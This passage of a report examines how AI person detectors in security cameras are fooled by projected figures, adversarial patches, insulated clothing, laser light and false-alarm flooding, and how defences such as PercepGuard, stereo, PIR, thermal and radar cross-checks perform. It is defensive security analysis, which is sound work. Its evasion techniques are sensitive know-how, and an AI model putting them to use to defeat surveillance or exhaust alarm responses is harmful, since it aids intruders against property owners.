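Buildings already contain many things that can be mistaken for people, such as posters, mannequins, televisions and reflections in windows. In the study of European street scenes described earlier, depictions and reflections were among the main sources of false pedestrian detections. Some businesses also install projected people on purpose. *The Talking Flat Ladies Have Risen From The Dead* (Haynes, 2021) describes looped projections of a person on a clear plastic panel, which companies marketed to airports and shops as virtual greeters. They looked dim in bright areas, but one left running in a dark shop after closing time would be much easier for a detector to find.

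There is little public data on how often such things cause alarms. *The consequences of false alerts*, an article in the security trade press, calls the false alarm rate an often ignored factor in the failure of security products. Individual complaints show that the problem exists but not how common it is. In *Issue with Camera False Recognition*, for example, an Arlo camera owner reports regularly getting alerts about a person when the backyard is empty.

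Even a very low error rate per frame can produce many alerts. A site with 200 cameras running at 25 frames a second records

200 × 25 × 86,400 = 432 million frames a day

At one false detection per million frames, it would have 432 false detections a day, or one every 200 seconds. If each caused an alert that took an operator 30 seconds to check, checking them all would take 3.6 hours a day.

An error rate of one per million frames is also hard to demonstrate. The earlier study of person tracking from the air found no false detections in 4,200 empty frames at its strictest threshold. The true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,400 frames, which would mean about 300,000 false detections a day at this site. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about 3 million independent empty frames without an error. A single camera records 3 million frames in 33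 hours, but neighbouring frames are so alike that the test would have to run much longer.

### Several detections in a row

A common remedy is to require detections in several consecutive frames. If errors were independent, requiring two in a row would reduce the 432 false alerts to about one every six years, and requiring three would reduce them to about one every six million years. But real errors are not independent, because a coat on a hook looks much the same in every frame. If four of the 432 false alerts came from stationary objects like this, a three-frame rule would remove most of the other 428 but leave those four.

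A projected figure also stays in view, appearing in 250 frames over ten seconds. If the detector found it in half of them at random, three detections in a row would be almost certain. Even at one frame in ten, the chance of three in a row would be about 20 per cent.

A projected figure does not have to be detected in every frame, because trackers are designed to tolerate detectors that briefly lose real people. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) explains that a tracker deletes an object only after a set number of frames without a matching detection. If that number is 25 and the detector has a one-in-five chance of detecting the figure in each frame, the chance that any given 25 frames contain no detection is 0.8²⁵, or about 0.4 per cent. A figure detected only intermittently can therefore remain a single tracked object.

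The alarm rule may also depend on where the person is standing. A fixed camera can estimate this from the bottom of the detected box, if the installer has measured the camera's height and angle. In the corridor, the camera is 3 metres above the floor and the wall is 10 metres away. If the projected figure's feet are half a metre above the floor, the line of sight through them would reach the floor

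10 × 3 / (3 − 0.5) = 12 metres

from the camera, which is 2 metres behind the wall. A figure 1.8 metres tall would also appear to be 2.16 metres tall. A rule that includes the position of the wall could reject it, but a life-size figure with its feet at the base of the wall would pass.

### Movement that fits a person

Man and colleagues designed a check called PercepGuard, which compares what an object looks like with how it moves. The tracker supplies a sequence of boxes, each with a position, a height and a width. A recurrent neural network, a model that reads a sequence one step at a time, predicts the object's class from these boxes alone. PercepGuard raises an alarm if

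class predicted from movement ≠ class predicted from appearance

For example, a "person" who stays directly ahead of a car travelling at 40 mph is probably a picture on another vehicle.

PercepGuard needs about five frames, which the researchers put at 0.17 seconds, assuming 30 frames a second. But their test videos ran at five frames a second, so five frames covered most of a second. PercepGuard also wrongly flagged 5 per cent of genuine objects, so a building that ignored every flagged person would miss about one real intruder in 20. The researchers recommend reporting an anomaly instead of ignoring the object.

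The table shows how often PercepGuard detected computed patterns that made YOLOv3 mistake a car for a person. In every row but the first, the attacker knew about PercepGuard and tried to defeat it.

| Attack | Extra information | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, attacker unaware of the check | None | 99.6–100% |
| Largest patch | None | 85.7% |
| Largest patch | Car's speed and relative speed | 99.4% |
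| Pattern over more than half the image | None | 42.4% |
| Pattern over more than half the image | Car's speed and relative speed | 96.9% |

The fourth row, which simulates a powerful projector, is the least reassuring. The rows with speed information look much better, but they come from a driving simulator and the others come from real street videos, so speed information may not explain all of the improvement. Knowing its own speed would not help a security camera fixed to a wall, because the camera never moves.

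In the road tests, PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks. Both misses were pictures of people on the television screen, filmed when the vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a plausible walking speed. The percentages for that screen are consistent with 10 detections out of 12. With so small a sample, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 48 per cent.

These misses matter more in a building than on a road. Most of the pictures failed because they moved at the speed of a truck, but a figure projected on a wall can stand still, as real people do, or play a film of someone walking. A movement check would mainly catch mistakes in the projection. For example, if somebody bumped a projector standing 10 metres from the wall and turned it by one degree, the figure would jump 17 centimetres. If the jump happened between two frames, the figure would appear to move at 4.4 metres a second, the speed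 of a fast run.

Attackers can also plan for movement checks. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes an attack on camera systems that follow a target, including a version designed to keep the movement plausible. The average detection rate for that version was 2.8 per cent, lower than PercepGuard's false alarm rate for genuine objects. Movement checks still have an advantage over some other defences. Man and colleagues compared PercepGuard with NIC, which looks for unusual activity inside a classifier, and found that NIC could not detect ordinary pictures because they had not been computed to disturb the model.

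Reifschneider (2026) argues in *When appearance and motion disagree* that PercepGuard's basic weakness is that it measures movement with the same camera the attacker has deceived. For ports, he proposes comparing the camera's label for a boat with its movement on radar. In simulated attacks by disguised boats heading straight for a target at 15 to 20 knots, a check on how fast the boat approached the target flagged 94 to 95 per cent, while a check on speed alone flagged 12 per cent. Flagging a boat that failed either check gave a false alarm rate of 4.9 per cent for harmless traffic. The study used ships' position reports in place of radar data, so its error rates are a poor guide to those in a corridor, but the principle of checking a camera's label against a separate sensor still applies there.

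### Depth, heat and radar in a corridor

Two cameras can test whether the figure is flat, if it is close enough. With the lens and sensor from the earlier examples and the cameras 10 centimetres apart, a body 30 centimetres deep changes the shift between the two images by about 1.5 pixels at 5 metres, but only 0.4 pixels at 10 metres. Placing the cameras a metre apart raises the 10-metre value to 4 pixels. The system can also compare the figure's distance with that of the empty wall, since a real person usually stands in front of the wall and a projected figure is on it. This comparison fails for a burglar pressed against the wall, and a mannequin passes both tests because it is solid.

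A passive infrared (PIR) sensor, the usual motion detector in home alarms, responds to changes in heat. As He and colleagues explain, a lens directs heat from different parts of the room onto two halves of a sensing element. A warm body crossing the room affects first one half and then the other. The sensor reports motion when

|V₊ − V₋| > V₀

where V₊ and V₋ are the voltages from the two halves and V₀ is the threshold. The strength of the signal depends on how much more heat the body radiates than the background:

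extra radiation = σ × (T_body⁴ − T_background⁴)

Here σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ and the temperatures are in kelvin. A body at 37°C in a room at 20°C radiates about 106 watts more per square metre than the wall behind it. Clothes are cooler than skin, and at 28°C they radiate about 48 watts more per square metre than the wall. A bright projection of 1,500 lux delivers about 5 watts of light per square metre, and the wall absorbs only part of that. The wall also warms slowly, so the sensor should not respond.

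Many battery-powered cameras sleep until a passive infrared (PIR) sensor wakes them, because continuous recording would drain the battery in about 5 hours, according to He and colleagues. If nothing warm moves, such a camera never films the projected figure, and the detector never runs.

Animals can trigger PIR sensors, and a person who stands still causes little change in the infrared they detect. In a room at 35°C, a 37°C body radiates only 13 watts per square metre more than the wall, an eighth of the difference at 20°C.

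A thermal camera would show the operator at most a faint trace of the projection, which would warm the wall by less than about half a degree, whereas a real person would appear bright. A television is warmer, but it would appear as a rectangle. Thermal cameras can also miss a real person. When Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested vehicle cameras, a strong heat source in view made the contrast-adjustment software compress the rest of the scene. Pedestrians faded into the background, and the detectors' accuracy score for them fell by up to 50 per cent. A modified contrast method limited the drop to 4 per cent.

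Radar motion sensors send out microwaves and measure how movement changes the frequency of the echo:

frequency shift = 2 × speed × transmitted frequency / speed of light

A person walking towards a 24-gigahertz radar sensor at 1.4 metres a second shifts the frequency of the reflected signal by 224 hertz. A film of a walker projected onto a wall causes no shift, because the wall does not move. But radar can pass through glass and thin walls, so the movement of a passer-by outside might seem to confirm a false figure inside. The sensor may also miss an intruder who keeps still.

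The table gives the results that the physics predicts when nothing else is moving nearby. They are not test results.

| What is in the corridor | Two cameras at short range | PIR sensor or thermal camera | Motion radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film of a walker on the wall | Flat | No body heat | No movement |
| Poster of a person | Flat | No body heat | No movement |
| Person on a television | Flat | At most a warm rectangle | No movement |
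| Mannequin | Solid | No body heat | No movement |
| Spot warmed by a laser | No figure | Heat, but no human outline | No movement |

A second sensor can contradict the camera only where both cover the same area. Passive infrared (PIR) sensors often reach 10 or 15 metres, while an outdoor camera may film people 50 metres away. A PIR sensor that hasn't triggered is therefore no evidence that the far end of a car park is empty.

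### Heat without a figure

The last row of the table describes an experiment in which He and colleagues used a laser to warm a small spot in the room to about body temperature, then moved the spot until the device responded. They made 100 attempts on each of 18 products, and all 1,800 succeeded, taking 12.8 seconds on average. In separate outdoor tests, the method worked from up to 120 metres away.

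The researchers kept searching until they found the sensor's detection zone, so the success rate shows that the zone could always be found, not that a warm spot anywhere would set off the alarm. They tested the products with factory settings, mostly in one living room. A smaller detection zone takes longer to find, but it also makes the product worse at detecting real intruders. Within these limits, the result is strong evidence that a PIR sensor alone cannot confirm that a person is present.

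The heat triggered the sensor, but the camera filmed an empty room, so a person detector that checked the clip should have found nobody. With a projected figure, the detector may find a person, but the PIR sensor records no heat. An alarm that requires both signals should reject either fake on its own. A projected figure and moving heat in the same place might satisfy both sensors, much as matched false objects could fool both a camera and a lidar. He and colleagues did not test the heat together with a picture.

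### Clothing that hides its wearer

Requiring two sensors to agree creates a different risk, because an intruder who hides from either one prevents the alarm. The April 2026 review by Dela Cruz and colleagues mostly covers hiding. Its discussion of false positives cites only two works, neither of which involves a projected person. One, from 2019, interferes with how a detector merges overlapping boxes, so that one object can produce many detections. The other, from 2023, makes trackers miss real objects and follow false ones.

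In an early example of hiding, researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven printed a coloured patch that made the detector YOLOv2 miss the person holding it. SecurityInfoWatch's *Researchers hack AI video analytics with color printout* reports that the patch had to face the camera and that the researchers needed the model's internal parameters to compute it.

The artist Simon Weckert has applied the idea to a shirt with blurry green and pink shapes. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) held the shirt up in front of a camera running a version of YOLO, and the box marked "person" disappeared until he took the shirt away. Weckert made the shirt in response to police cameras at a Berlin underground station, but he does not know which model they use, so he cannot promise that it works on them. He plans a new pattern for each new version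 of YOLO.

Clothing can also hide a person from detectors that use thermal cameras. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) fixed small squares of insulation inside clothes, in positions chosen by an algorithm. The squares showed up as dark patches in the thermal image. The clothes hid the wearer from YOLOv9 in 80 per cent of tests indoors and 77 per cent outdoors. Squares in random positions did so in only 27 and 23 per cent, so the effect depends on the arrangement and not only on blocking heat.

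These clothes look ordinary to a normal camera, which should still detect the wearer. But a system that rejects projections by requiring both cameras to detect a person would usually miss this intruder.

Light aimed at a camera can also hide people. Auburn University's *Assistant professor in CSSE exposes vulnerability in AI-powered security cameras* (2025) describes laser light that stopped smart doorbells from detecting people, and the earlier lens-ghost test on a Ring camera also suppressed detections instead of creating a false intruder. Movement checks don't help against these methods because the system doesn't track people it hasn't detected.

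### What the operator can see

If the alert reaches a control room, an operator looks at the video. The operator should recognise a computed pattern as fake, but a projected photograph looks like a person to them too. A missing shadow, looping movement or bricks showing through a jacket may still give it away.

The operator can also switch on the corridor lights, which makes a projected figure look pale, while a real person becomes easier to see and casts new shadows. A view from another camera may reveal that the figure is flat. Speaking to the figure through a loudspeaker is less conclusive, since a burglar may also stay silent. A guard who walks up to the wall will know for certain, but that takes time and draws the guard away from other parts of the building.

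Reifschneider cites a simulated surveillance exercise in which two-thirds of operators missed an important event in the area they were watching, and experienced staff did no better than novices. An automatic alert should help by directing attention to one camera, so this result does not measure how often operators would accept a projected figure as real.

In *Threat image projection in CCTV*, Neil, Thomas and Baker (2007) noted that how well a surveillance system works depends largely on its operators, yet few studies had tested them. Threat image projection is a technique from airport X-ray screening in which software, not a projector, inserts pictures of weapons into images of bags to check whether staff notice them. A similar test with pictures of projected intruders could measure how often operators recognise them as fake.

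### When false alarms keep coming

A single false alarm wastes a few minutes. He and colleagues warn that frequent ones have a "cry wolf" effect, making owners doubt real alarms. For example, if a camera detects one real intruder and causes 52 false alarms in a year, one alert in 53 is real. If somebody triggers ten more false alarms a night for 30 nights, the proportion falls to one in 353. The operator then has more reason to ignore the next alert, although it deserves as quick a response as before, especially if the false alarms were preparation for a burglary.

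Owners may then mute the camera, shrink its detection zone or raise the confidence threshold, each of which also makes a real intruder easier to miss. According to *The consequences of false alerts*, companies discard or underuse security products that do not work well in practice. Repeated triggering can also shut a camera down by draining its battery. In He and colleagues' tests, continuous false motion drained the batteries of 15 cameras in 5 to 16 hours, whereas six of those cameras still had at least 97 per cent of their charge after 16.5 hours of normal use. A projected figure could have this effect only on a camera that it can wake, which excludes those that depend on a PIR sensor.

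Many American cities also fine owners for false alarms that bring out officers, often between 75 and 250 dollars each. British police forces can withdraw their response from an alarm system after repeated false calls, which leaves the building dependent on its own guards even when an intruder is real.
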